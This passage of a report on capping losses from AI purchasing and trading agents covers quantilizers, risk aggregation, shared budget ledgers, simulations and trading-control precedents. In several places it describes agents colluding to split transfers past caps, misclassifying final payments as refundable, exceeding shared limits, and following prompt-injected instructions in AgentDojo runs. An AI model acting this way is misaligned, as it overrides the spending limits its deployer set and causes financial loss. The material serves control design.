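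The importer could keep the factor at ten by having the agent rank whole plans of ten orders and choose from the best tenth. The agent could instead choose each order from the best 79%, but this would leave it little room to improve on the buyer.

The condition that costs are never negative also excludes some ordinary cases. Suppose the buyer's habits have hidden costs of $10,000 and offsetting hidden benefits of $10,000. A quantilizer might keep the habits that cause the costs and drop those that bring the benefits, so a net cost of zero under the baseline doesn't guarantee a low net cost under the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) lists this among the known weaknesses, along with poor behaviour in repeated games.

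Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted. The quantilizers beat agents trained to maximise the score in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation of human players in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn the baseline from recorded play, so errors in copying it may have offset the advantage of quantilizing.

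A purchasing agent would face the same problem. A human buyer would ignore instructions to an AI hidden in an invoice, but a language model trained to imitate the buyer might follow them, and the bound would then apply to the wrong baseline. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the broader question of where trusted distributions come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical because making an agent optimise less strongly restricts all its planning and execution, which it argues reduces performance too much.

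*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) shows how to choose the factor from data. The method starts with a safe policy and a better-performing but untested one. It limits how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Records from the safe policy determine how high the limit can go while keeping the expected loss near a chosen target. In a test where a model designed artificial sequences, over 80% of its designs soon became infeasible without this control. Moderate limits kept that rate down and slightly improved the best results, because the model wasted fewer attempts.

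The guarantee includes an error term that depends on how much changing one record would change the limit. It holds only if the mix of situations stays stable and the deployer can calculate how likely each policy is to take an action. An importer that rents its model through an API may be unable to calculate this.

| Method | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | Something enforces a maximum loss on every action | Leaks and open-ended promises have no maximum, and honest work can use up the budget |
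| Cantelli's inequality and worst-case shortfall | The deployer knows the true mean and standard deviation | A short record misses the rare large loss, or the tail is so heavy that no standard deviation exists |
| Hoeffding, Bernstein and counting | A hard cap on each loss, and independent runs of an unchanged agent | Runs share a flaw, or the deployer mistakes a bound on the mean for a bound on one run |
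| Distributionally robust optimisation | The true distribution lies within the chosen set | The set leaves out a new kind of loss, or is so wide that the decision is overcautious |
| Conformal risk control | Past actions and the next one are exchangeable, with correct labels | Attackers or new tasks change the mix, or an average hides a rare and dangerous field |
| Quantilizer | A trusted baseline with a low expected cost, and costs that are never negative | The harm depends on a sequence of choices, or the agent copies the baseline badly |

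## Adding up exposure across agents and over time

Suppose a company runs two agents, each with a 0.9% chance of losing $100 in any week, and the two never lose money in the same week. Each agent's 1% value-at-risk is zero, because it loses money in fewer than 1% of weeks. But the pair loses $100 in 1.8% of weeks, so its 1% value-at-risk is $100. A manager who added up the agents' separate values-at-risk would wrongly conclude that the pair's is zero.

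The gap can grow with the number of agents. The table shows 50 such agents under three patterns of failure. Each agent fails in 0.9% of weeks under all three.

| Pattern of failure | Value-at-risk (1%) | Expected shortfall (worst 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fail independently | $300 | $312 |
| All 50 fail in the same weeks | $0 | $4,500 |
| A changing group of 44 fails together, in 1.02% of weeks | $4,400 | $4,400 |

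Perfect correlation gives a value-at-risk of zero here, even though it sounds like the most cautious assumption, because the joint failure happens in only 0.9% of weeks. Value-at-risk is highest when joint failures are slightly smaller but happen just often enough to pass the 1% threshold.

*Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) develops a way to calculate the highest and lowest value-at-risk a total could have when the analyst knows each risk's distribution but not how the risks depend on one another. It finds that knowing that losses tend to occur together usually does little to lower the upper bound. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with eight heavy-tailed risks, such as losses in a bank's eight business lines. The 0.1% value-at-risk of the total could be from 31 to 465, while the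 eight individual values-at-risk add up to 245. Banks often reported such a sum as an upper limit and then deducted 10% to 30% for diversification, although in this example the true figure could be nearly twice the sum.

Expected shortfall doesn't have this problem. Take the worst 1% of weeks for the whole fleet. In those weeks, no agent's average loss can exceed its average over its own worst 1% of weeks. Adding up the agents gives

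ES(total) ≤ ES(agent 1) + ES(agent 2) + …

For the original pair, expected shortfall is $90 for each agent and $100 for the two combined, well below the $180 sum. Value-at-risk never exceeds expected shortfall at the same level, so the sum of the agents' expected shortfalls is also an upper limit on the worst possible combined value-at-risk. For the 50 agents, this limit is $4,500, close to the $4,400 in the table.

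A deployer rarely knows an agent's expected shortfall, but it can add up hard caps on losses. If each of 50 agents can lose at most $100, the fleet can lose at most $5,000. This limit holds whatever the odds of failure, even if all the agents fail at once.

### Agents that fail for the same reason

A low measured correlation gives little reassurance. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) considers 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default and with correlations below 0.1. All 1,000 could still default together with a probability of 0.1%, because this would add only about 0.1 to the correlation between any two of them. The worst-case 0.1% value-at-risk is therefore 50 times the figure that applies if this once-in-a-thousand-years event has not yet appeared.

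For agents, a shared model could cause such an event. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when agents share a model, the fleet's expected shortfall per agent stays at or above a fixed minimum, however large the fleet grows. Suppose a flaw in the model makes every agent lose $100 in 0.5% of weeks. These weeks make up half of the worst 1%, so the expected shortfall is at least $50 per agent for a fleet of any size.

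Using different models removes that flaw, but Nagaraj and Lee show that losses can still rise together if agents copy one another more under stress. They call this assumption a conjecture, and the experimental evidence they cite is mixed. In a replay of a herding experiment, language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. When the researchers told the models to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. A deployer therefore can't assume that its agents will herd, but the instructions it gives them may make herding more likely.

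### Why agents need a shared ledger

Suppose a company can tolerate a loss of $250,000 and gives each of 50 purchasing agents a cap of $50,000. The caps add up to $2.5 million. The company could instead divide the $250,000 equally, but then no agent could buy anything for more than $5,000, even on a day when the other 49 bought nothing.

A shared budget would let a busy agent use what the others don't need, but the agents can overspend it together if each checks only its own spending. In an example from *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), two agents share a budget of 10 and each spends 6, so each finds its own spending within the limit even though the total is 12.

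Heng also tested teams of agents with a shared limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs, issuing 57 to 72 commands each. When Heng showed the agents a live count, the median number of commands fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. When software kept the count and refused the 21st command, every team stopped at 20. Separate quotas of 14 and 6 for two of the agents also kept teams within the limit. The teams with quotas made slightly more progress than those with the shared count, but Heng had also removed a sign-off requirement for the teams with quotas.

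Even a shared ledger can fail if agents check it before acting and record their usage afterwards. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) had three agents share a budget of 60 units, with each call to a language model using 23. In each of 30 trials, all three checked the balance before any had recorded its usage, so together they used 69 units. When the software instead reserved an estimated 31 units before each call, no trial exceeded the budget. But only one agent could make its call, because two reservations would have totalled 62 units, even though two calls would have used only 46. The trials were nearly identical, so they show that the fault can occur but not how often it occurs in practice.

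### Reserve, confirm or cancel

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a system that reserves part of the budget before every action. It keeps a ledger for each agent, each workflow (a job that several agents share) and the tenant (the organisation that owns them all).

1. The agent proposes an action. Software outside the agent's control identifies the type of action from the tool and the request. If it can't identify the type, it uses the most expensive one that could apply.
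2. A pricing program sets the charge, based on the loss likely to remain after refunds and other recoveries.
3. The software checks all three ledgers. If the charge would push any of them over its limit, it blocks the action.
4. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three ledgers in a single step, so that no other agent can use the same part of the budget.
5. If the action goes through, the software confirms the reservation. If the agent cancels the action, it releases the reservation.

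Suppose an action carries a charge of $7,500, and the agent has $10,000 left, the workflow $30,000 and the tenant $6,000. The software blocks the action because the charge exceeds what the tenant has left, even though the agent and the workflow have enough. If a person approves the action anyway, the charge goes to a separate audited allowance and leaves the ordinary limits unchanged.

Releasing a reservation too early can let agents spend the same money twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a budget for two payments, one for each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes that A has failed and returns its share to the budget. B spends that share, and then A's original payment completes, so the workers have made three payments on a budget for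 two.

Zhu and Wang would keep A's share reserved until there is reliable proof that the payment did or did not happen. If no proof ever arrives, the share stays reserved permanently. This wastes some of the budget, but releasing the share would mean treating a missing reply as evidence that no money moved. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same principle in a working system for running agents. After a crash, the system marks an action with an unclear result as unknown and doesn't automatically repeat it.

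Network failures also limit how freely agents can share a budget. Zhu and Wang show that two groups of agents that can't communicate risk overspending if both can spend the same unallocated money. To avoid that risk, each group can spend only what the company set aside for it in advance. A company that needs its agents to work through an outage must give up some of the flexibility of a shared budget.

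### A simulated fleet of purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested their budget on a simulated company with 50 purchasing agents and a tolerance of $250,000 per trading day. In one version, each agent had only a $50,000 cap per purchase and a limit on how often it could buy. In the other, the agents also shared a $250,000 budget.

The simulated day had 1,000 time steps. For most of it, purchases were infrequent, with a median value of about $15,000. Then, for 50 steps, a supplier's price rise made each agent 100 times as likely to propose a purchase. The company recovered 75% of a purchase's value on average. To allow for worse cases, each purchase counted against the shared budget at 52% of its value, which losses would exceed only 5% of the time.

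With local caps alone, the company's losses exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, losses stayed within the tolerance in every run and averaged about 0.48 times the tolerance. At a charge of 52%, a full budget allows about $480,000 of purchases, and a 25% loss on those is $120,000. The shared budget therefore allowed purchases worth nearly twice the company's tolerance, which was safe only as long as the company recovered enough of the money.

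As the fleet grew, average losses under local caps rose to 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. Under the shared budget, they stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance. The ratio under local caps rose because the tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the fleet became 20 times larger. If the tolerance had grown in proportion, the ratio would have stayed near 2.4. But a company can add agents much faster than it can add capital, so the results with a fixed tolerance are still a useful warning.

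In another test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the local caps. The whole amount went through, and total losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 however finely the agents split the transfer, because the charge depended on the value of the payments and not their number. That used about 95% of the budget and left little for honest agents. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget cut the amount that got through to $200,000, and the overall limit held even against 40 colluding agents.

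Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker that halts the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. When losses were observed immediately, they ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With a 50-step delay, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance, little better than with local caps alone. The burst lasted only 50 steps, so most of the damage had happened before the breaker acted.

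Before the price rise, the shared budget allowed all routine purchases. It then allowed only 14% of the burst, and once the budget ran out, routine purchases had to wait for the next window. Halving the budget still allowed 93% of routine purchases before the burst. Letting a person approve up to 50 more purchases per window restored activity after the burst to 93%, but added $75,000 in recorded exposure.

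Separate limits for each workflow also helped. When a faulty workflow and a healthy one shared a budget, the healthy one completed only 48% of its work. Capping each workflow at 60% of the budget raised this to 89%. The two caps add up to 120%, which is safe because the tenant's ledger still limits the total. The simulation left out refunds, which would have freed up some of the budget, so it probably overstates how much ordinary work goes unfinished.

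### When the shared budget failed

The shared budget kept losses within the tolerance only when its charges were correct. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways the charges could be incorrect.

| Condition | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges at half their true level | 32% |
| Agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared trigger lowers recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
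| The same trigger, with charges corrected after five steps | 39% |

The ledger's arithmetic was correct in all of these tests. Halving the charges has the same effect as doubling the budget, and a doubled budget failed in up to 33% of runs. When agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they could move $1 million instead of $459,000. The software is supposed to identify the type of action itself, but the list of types could contain a mistake, or a supplier could withdraw a refund policy without notice.

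The shared trigger is the most worrying failure because it can happen without anyone cheating. The charge allows for an occasional purchase with poor recovery but assumes most others will do better. If 50 agents buy the same material during a panic, they may all try to cancel when the price falls, and the supplier may refuse every refund. At 25% recovery, $480,000 of purchases would lose $360,000. Detecting the change quickly helps only a little, since correcting the charges after five steps still left losses above the tolerance in 39% of runs. Correcting them after ten steps was no better than not correcting them at all.

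Charging face value prevents both the false-refund failure and the shared-trigger failure, because it doesn't count on recovering anything, but less work gets done. In a test with a mix of refundable and final purchases, the budget with reduced charges let through 1.8 times as much value as a face-value cap. A company could reasonably accept that reduction until it has seen how its suppliers handle refunds when many buyers want them at once.

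If a company uses reduced charges, it should err on the high side. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set charges at four times their true level, only 5% of the proposed value went through. A company would notice that within a day, but charges that are too low may cause no visible trouble until a burst occurs.

### Evidence that shared context produces shared actions

The simulation assumes that agents respond together to a shared trigger. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks: τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, and AgentDojo, which tests resistance to prompt injection. They looked for actions with outside effects, such as payments, refunds and deletions. These actions made up 22% of the agents' tool calls.

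In repeated attempts at each of 165 τ-bench tasks, agents chose the same outside actions far more often than chance would explain. This is a weak test of a shared trigger, because agents with the same instructions should act similarly anyway.

The AgentDojo result is more relevant because the agents were working on different tasks. Each of 35 malicious instructions appeared in at least 20 runs. On average, 84% of the runs with a given instruction led to the same outside action, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%. An attacker who plants one instruction in a document that many agents read could therefore set off many similar actions at once.

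Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that such correlation is the common case, because their benchmarks deliberately gave many agents the same context. The benchmarks don't measure how often agents at a real company meet the same trigger, or how large the resulting losses would be. A deployer can partly check this by listing the price feeds, documents and instructions its agents share.

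### Choosing the window

A short window limits bursts of spending. With a budget of $20,000 a day, the furniture maker's agent can't send out a month's money in an afternoon. But if the budget refills at midnight, the agent could spend $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after. A rolling window, which adds up all charges from the previous 24 hours, keeps the total at or below $20,000 in any 24-hour period.

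A daily limit does little against fraud spread over many days. A fraudster who takes $1,000 every working day would collect about $250,000 in a year, more than the company's loss capacity of $200,000, without coming close to the daily limit. A monthly limit might catch this, but honest payments count towards it too. Suppose they usually come to $150,000 a month and sometimes reach $170,000. The limit would have to be at least $170,000 to avoid blocking real bills, which would leave a fraudster at least $20,000 in a typical month, or $240,000 a year.

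Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found the same problem when they simulated a slow campaign over three windows. With a fresh budget in each window, 72% of the campaign got through. They also tried a single limit of 1.5 times the tolerance across all three windows, but it either shut down ordinary work or made no difference.

Automatic refills weaken both kinds of limit. An agent that reaches its daily cap because of a fault will start again the next day with the same fault, and a slow campaign gets a new allowance every month. At a minimum, the company should keep the budget closed after an unexplained burst until someone has investigated.

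The company could also release each charge only after somebody confirms the payment, for example by matching the invoice to goods in the warehouse. Suppose it allows $20,000 a day and at most $100,000 in unconfirmed payments at any time. If nobody checks the accounts, the agent stops after five days. Two complete failures would then cost at most $200,000, even if the company took three weeks to notice each one. As with a permission to pay that expires every five days, this rule stops a slow fraud only if the check can detect it.

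## How trading firms and their regulators limit automated orders

Trading firms were letting software send orders long before AI agents existed. A faulty trading program can commit more money in a second than the furniture maker's agent is allowed to spend in a week, so firms and regulators use several limits at once.

| Control | What it limits | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Order-size check | The value of a single order | Before the order |
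| Price check | How far an order's price may be from the market price | Before the order |
| Position limit | The largest holding in one instrument or market | Before the order, if software enforces it and counts waiting orders |
| Capital threshold | The total a firm or customer may commit | Before the order |
| Loss limit | The losses so far | After trades lose money |
| Kill switch | All further orders from a program or firm | After someone notices a problem |
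| Market circuit breaker | All trading in a share or market | After prices move sharply |

A position limit can fail if the software counts only current holdings. Suppose a program is allowed to hold up to $1 million of one company's shares. It holds $900,000 and has $80,000 of buy orders waiting when it sends another for $50,000. The software accepts the new order because it would bring holdings to only $950,000, but the total could reach $1.03 million if every order is filled. For the same reason, a shared ledger for a group of agents has to reserve money before the agents spend it.

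Loss limits and kill switches act later than checks made before each order. A kill switch cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones, but the firm still owns the shares the program has bought, and their price can keep falling. European Union rules in force since 2018 therefore require firms that trade by algorithm to have both a kill switch and checks before each order. They also require a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member switches it back on.

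An error at Citigroup in May 2022 shows the difference between a hard cap and a soft one. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest triggered only warnings, which the trader could dismiss without reading them all. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

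### Position limits without loss probabilities

US regulators limit how many futures contracts a trader can hold, without estimating anyone's chance of a loss. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Shortly before delivery, a trader who holds enough contracts to buy corn could demand more corn than the sellers can find, then charge them almost any price to release them from their contracts.

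The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits speculative holdings in 25 such contracts. As the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* explains, the limit in the spot month, when delivery is near, is at most 25% of the estimated deliverable supply. For corn it is 1,200 contracts, or 6 million bushels. Outside the spot month, the limits for nine agricultural contracts generally follow open interest, the number of contracts outstanding:

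limit = 10% of the first 50,000 contracts + 2.5% of the rest

A market with 250,000 open contracts would have a limit of 10,000. The CFTC still needs an estimate of supply to set the spot-month limits, but it can check that estimate. According to the law firm Katten's *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives*, the exchanges supplied the data and the CFTC verified them.

These limits protect the market more than the trader, who could stay within them and still go bankrupt. But a deployer can use the same method. The furniture maker knows how much timber its workshop can cut in a month, so it could block any order that would raise the month's deliveries far above that amount. This cap would apply in addition to the dollar budget and block some mistaken orders that the budget would allow.

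Other features of the CFTC's rules would suit agents. The limit for crude oil falls from 6,000 contracts to 5,000 and then 4,000 in the last three business days before trading ends, when traders have little time to reverse a position. A deployer could similarly lower an agent's limit as a cancellation deadline approaches. The CFTC also generally adds together the positions in accounts that share an owner, a controller or a substantially identical trading strategy. By that standard, 50 purchasing agents with the same model and instructions would count as one trader.

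The exemptions are harder to copy for AI agents. A grain merchant may exceed the limit to hedge, meaning to offset a price risk in its ordinary business. If the rules do not list its type of hedge, the merchant can apply to an exchange for an exemption. Once the exchange approves, the final rule in the Federal Register (2021) lets the merchant exceed the federal limit at its own risk while the CFTC reviews the approval. If the need was sudden, the merchant may apply up to five business days after exceeding the limit. A merchant whose application fails can sell the extra contracts, but a company may be unable to recover a payment that its agent made before getting approval.

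### Gross and net exposure at Société Générale

A trader who owns $10 million of one stock and has sold short $9 million of another has a gross exposure of $19 million and a net exposure of $1 million. The net figure is a good guide to risk if the two stocks move together. If the first falls by 10% and the second rises by 10%, the trader loses $1.9 million, nearly twice the net exposure.

Net exposure is also easy to falsify. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, was supposed to buy one set of futures and sell a similar one to profit from small price differences. His desk's limit was €125 million of net exposure. By January 2008 he had bought about €50 billion of stock index futures, more than the bank's market value, and entered fictitious trades that appeared to offset them. The bank discovered the position and sold it over three days as markets fell. It lost €4.9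 billion, after deducting a profit of about €1.5 billion that he had made and hidden the year before.

A limit on gross exposure would have made Kerviel's fraud much harder. Fictitious sales reduce net exposure but increase gross exposure, so his would have raised his gross exposure from about €50 billion to about €100 billion. But honest arbitrage also needs large gross positions to make small profits. A firm can therefore combine a low limit on net exposure with a higher one on gross exposure.

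The furniture maker has a smaller version of the same problem if its agent records refunds. Suppose the agent pays a supplier $20,000 and then enters a credit note for $15,000. If the ledger subtracts the credit at once, the agent can spend another $15,000 that day, even though the credit note may be false. The company should reduce the charge only when the refund reaches its bank account.

### Knight Capital

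Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading volume in listed US shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 is the best-documented case of an automated system running past its limits. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that settled the case. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings.

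Knight Capital's order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders. In late July, the company installed new code so that customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a feature the company had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, the company moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a parent order was filled, and it did not retest the feature.

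A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody else checked the work. When the programme started on 1 August, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, where it kept sending child orders because its counter no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight Capital ended up with about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

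The company had several controls that might have limited the damage.

| Existing control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| A $2 million gross limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades | No software connected the limit to the sending of orders |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They ignored outstanding orders, and no automatic cap covered the whole firm |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after execution, displayed no limits, sent no alerts and lagged when volume was high |
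| A price check that capped orders at 9.5% from the market price | It did not cover these orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Automatic shutdown after losses | It covered only some strategies of one trading group |

A block at the $2 million limit would have acted almost at once, because the company's gross position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the account held trades from several sources. Net exposure would also have been misleading, because across all the stocks it was only about $350 million, less than the company lost.

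The SEC notes that Knight Capital could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check is useful because it doesn't require a dollar limit. The deployer of a purchasing agent can likewise compare total payments with the purchase orders that staff have approved.

The attempt to repair the router made things worse. Knight Capital had no written procedure for such an incident, so engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those as well. The company could have caught the problem before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

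### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The rule that Knight Capital broke was less than two years old. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5 for brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that lend their access to customers. They must:

- block orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole
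- block orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they appear to be duplicates
- have controls to ensure that orders comply with regulatory requirements
- keep the financial controls under their own direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions
- describe the controls in writing and review them at least once a year
- have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply with the rule

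The rule does not set the size of the threshold, so each firm has to work out its own. It does require the threshold to stop orders from reaching the market, and it prevents customers from loosening their own limits. A deployer should similarly keep the ledger where the agent cannot alter it.

Knight Capital had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Ten months before the failure, the company had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live prices. It fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined the company $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, a small amount compared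 with the loss from the router failure.

### What bank regulators do when models fail

Kerviel's fraud and Knight Capital's software error are examples of operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, used to let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for this risk. Each bank had to estimate the annual loss it would exceed only once in a thousand years, usually from a decade or so of its own records plus outside data and expert judgment.

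In 2016 the Committee proposed to abolish these models. It argued that they were too complex, and that banks' methods varied so much that nobody could compare the results. The replacement, which it adopted in 2017, is

capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

Here B depends on the bank's size, measured mainly by its income, and L is 15 times its average annual operational loss over the past ten years. To calculate B, the bank takes 12% of the first €1 billion of the size measure, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. For a bank with a size measure of €2 billion, B is €270 million. If it loses €18 million a year on average, L is also €270 million and the bank needs exactly that much capital. If its average loss is twice as high, it needs about €335 million. Even if it lost nothing in those ten years, it needs about €146 million.

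Gareth Peters and colleagues argued in 2016 that the formula responds poorly to actual risk and can produce unstable results, and that regulators should have standardised the internal models instead. A bank's size is a poor measure of how carefully it checks its software. Regulators may also set the logarithmic multiplier to one, as the EU and Britain have done, and past losses then have almost no effect on the requirement. The old models were meant to be more precise, but a bank could hardly use ten years of losses to test its estimate of a loss expected once in a thousand years.

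For market risk, the Committee still lets banks use internal models, but only for risk factors with enough real prices. For a factor such as the yield on one company's bonds, a bank needs either 100 real prices in a year, or 24 with at least four in every 90-day period. If a factor fails this test, the bank must hold enough capital to cover its losses in a severe stress scenario. If the supervisor rejects the bank's scenario, the bank must use the maximum possible loss, which amounts to holding capital equal to face value.

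Banks objected that an early version of this test penalised bonds that trade heavily in some months and hardly at all in others. The Committee relaxed the limit on gaps between prices in 2019. Any such threshold is still partly arbitrary, because a bank with 23 prices a year knows almost as much as one with 24.

A deployer could adopt the same order of preference, using an estimate where the data pass a predefined test, a stress scenario where they fail it, and face value where nobody can defend a scenario. The test would have to be much stricter for fraud, because a hundred fraud-free payments rule out only fraud rates above about 3%, whereas a hundred bond prices show a good deal about how the price usually moves.

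### Do limits and circuit breakers reduce losses?

The evidence on position limits is weak. When the CFTC reviewed the research for a proposed rule in 2013, it found no consensus on whether speculation harms commodity markets or whether limits help. Most studies also measure prices and volatility, so they offer little evidence on whether a limit protects the trader subject to it. A judge had blocked an earlier set of limits because the agency had not determined that they were necessary, according to GlobalCapital's *Court Nixes CFTC Position Limits*.

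A position limit can fail when it covers only one exchange. In August 2006 the New York Mercantile Exchange told the hedge fund Amaranth to reduce its natural gas positions. A US Senate investigation found that Amaranth moved them to another exchange, which had no such limits, and held more contracts in total. Amaranth collapsed the following month after losing more than $6 billion. Federal limits now generally apply across exchanges, but cash-settled natural gas contracts have a separate spot-month limit at each exchange.

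The federal limits leave another gap because they cover swaps, which are privately negotiated contracts, only if the swaps' material terms are identical to those of a listed contract. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, expects this narrow definition to capture only a small share of swaps (*Beyond the Limit*, 2026 presentation). An agent's budget has a similar gap if it covers bank transfers but not card payments.

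The evidence on circuit breakers is better but mixed. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes. They began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause in trading of the main stock index future. This suggests that even a very short halt can help, although nobody knows what would have happened without it. In a 2019 study of later pauses in individual shares on Nasdaq, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that pauses helped traders settle on a new price, but that volatility and trading costs rose afterwards.

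A breaker can also cause the selling it is meant to stop, because traders rush to sell before it halts trading. In January 2016 China introduced one that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On its fourth day, prices fell by 5%, trading paused, and prices reached the 7% threshold within about two minutes of the restart. The market had been open for less than half an hour in all, and regulators suspended the breaker that night. The US breaker, with thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%, halted trading four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found no sign that traders had rushed to sell before those halts, though its members had helped to design the system.

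Neither kind of evidence tests a hard cap on one company's own orders. The case for those caps rests more on arithmetic and on failures such as Knight Capital's. Knight had set a limit that would have worked but did not enforce it.

### What regulators say about agents that trade

Regulators have so far mostly described the risks. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that they can profit from market stress, and then act in ways that make it more likely. In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees US brokers, said the risks firms should consider include agents exceeding their authority or acting without human approval. It suggested guardrails to restrict what agents can do.

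In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to check every action an agent takes. If many agents respond to the same trigger in the same way, they could make a crisis worse. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of agents cause herding. The simulations could also help the Bank decide whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

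In January, British members of Parliament criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

In the United States, the CFTC held a public forum on AI trading agents on 28 October 2026. The agenda covered which CFTC requirements might apply when an agent trades on someone's behalf, but announced no decision, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). At the forum, CFTC chairman Michael Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views, as Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports. He also asked who would be accountable for software that trades for its users, and gave the example of a refrigerator that invests in cryptocurrency, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC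 Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026).

Human traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) were less eager to adopt trading agents, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their view fits Breeden's description of how firms use agents now.

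None of these statements sets a numerical limit for AI agents. In the United States, however, Rule 15c3-5 covers every order that goes through a broker's market access. If a customer's AI agent sends an order above the customer's threshold, the broker's system has to block it, just as it would block a human trader's order.

### What carries over to other agents

The controls that act before an order is sent are the most applicable to AI agents. A deployer can check the size of each payment, add it to the commitments still outstanding, and block anything that would take the total over the cap. It can also write down in advance who may halt the agent, and require them to cut off its access before anyone looks for the fault.

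Price checks work less well because a trading firm can compare an order with the share's current price, but a custom-made cabinet hinge has no market price. The furniture maker could compare an invoice with what it paid last time and block increases above, say, 10%. That would catch a misplaced decimal point, but not a fraudster who copies a genuine invoice and changes only the account number.

Trading firms can also usually get out of a bad position by making the opposite trade. In many markets, a clearing house guarantees each trade and collects money from both sides as prices change. Knight Capital kept its loss to about 7% of its $6.65 billion gross position because it could sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold. A purchasing agent that pays a fraudster cannot make an opposite trade, and the whole amount may be lost. A trading firm might therefore safely allow gross positions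 larger than its loss capacity, but a purchasing agent's deployer should not assume that it can safely allow spending above its loss capacity.

Trading limits also depend on a single unit of account. A firm can add up shares, bonds and futures because each has a price in dollars, though a net total can still mislead. An agent that can also delete records or make safety promises needs separate limits for those actions, which have no such price.

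Brokers also have the advantage that their customers' orders must pass through a system the broker controls. Rule 15c3-5 does not apply to a furniture maker or its bank, so the company has to arrange for a system that its agent must go through to spend money.

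## Enforcing spending caps on agents
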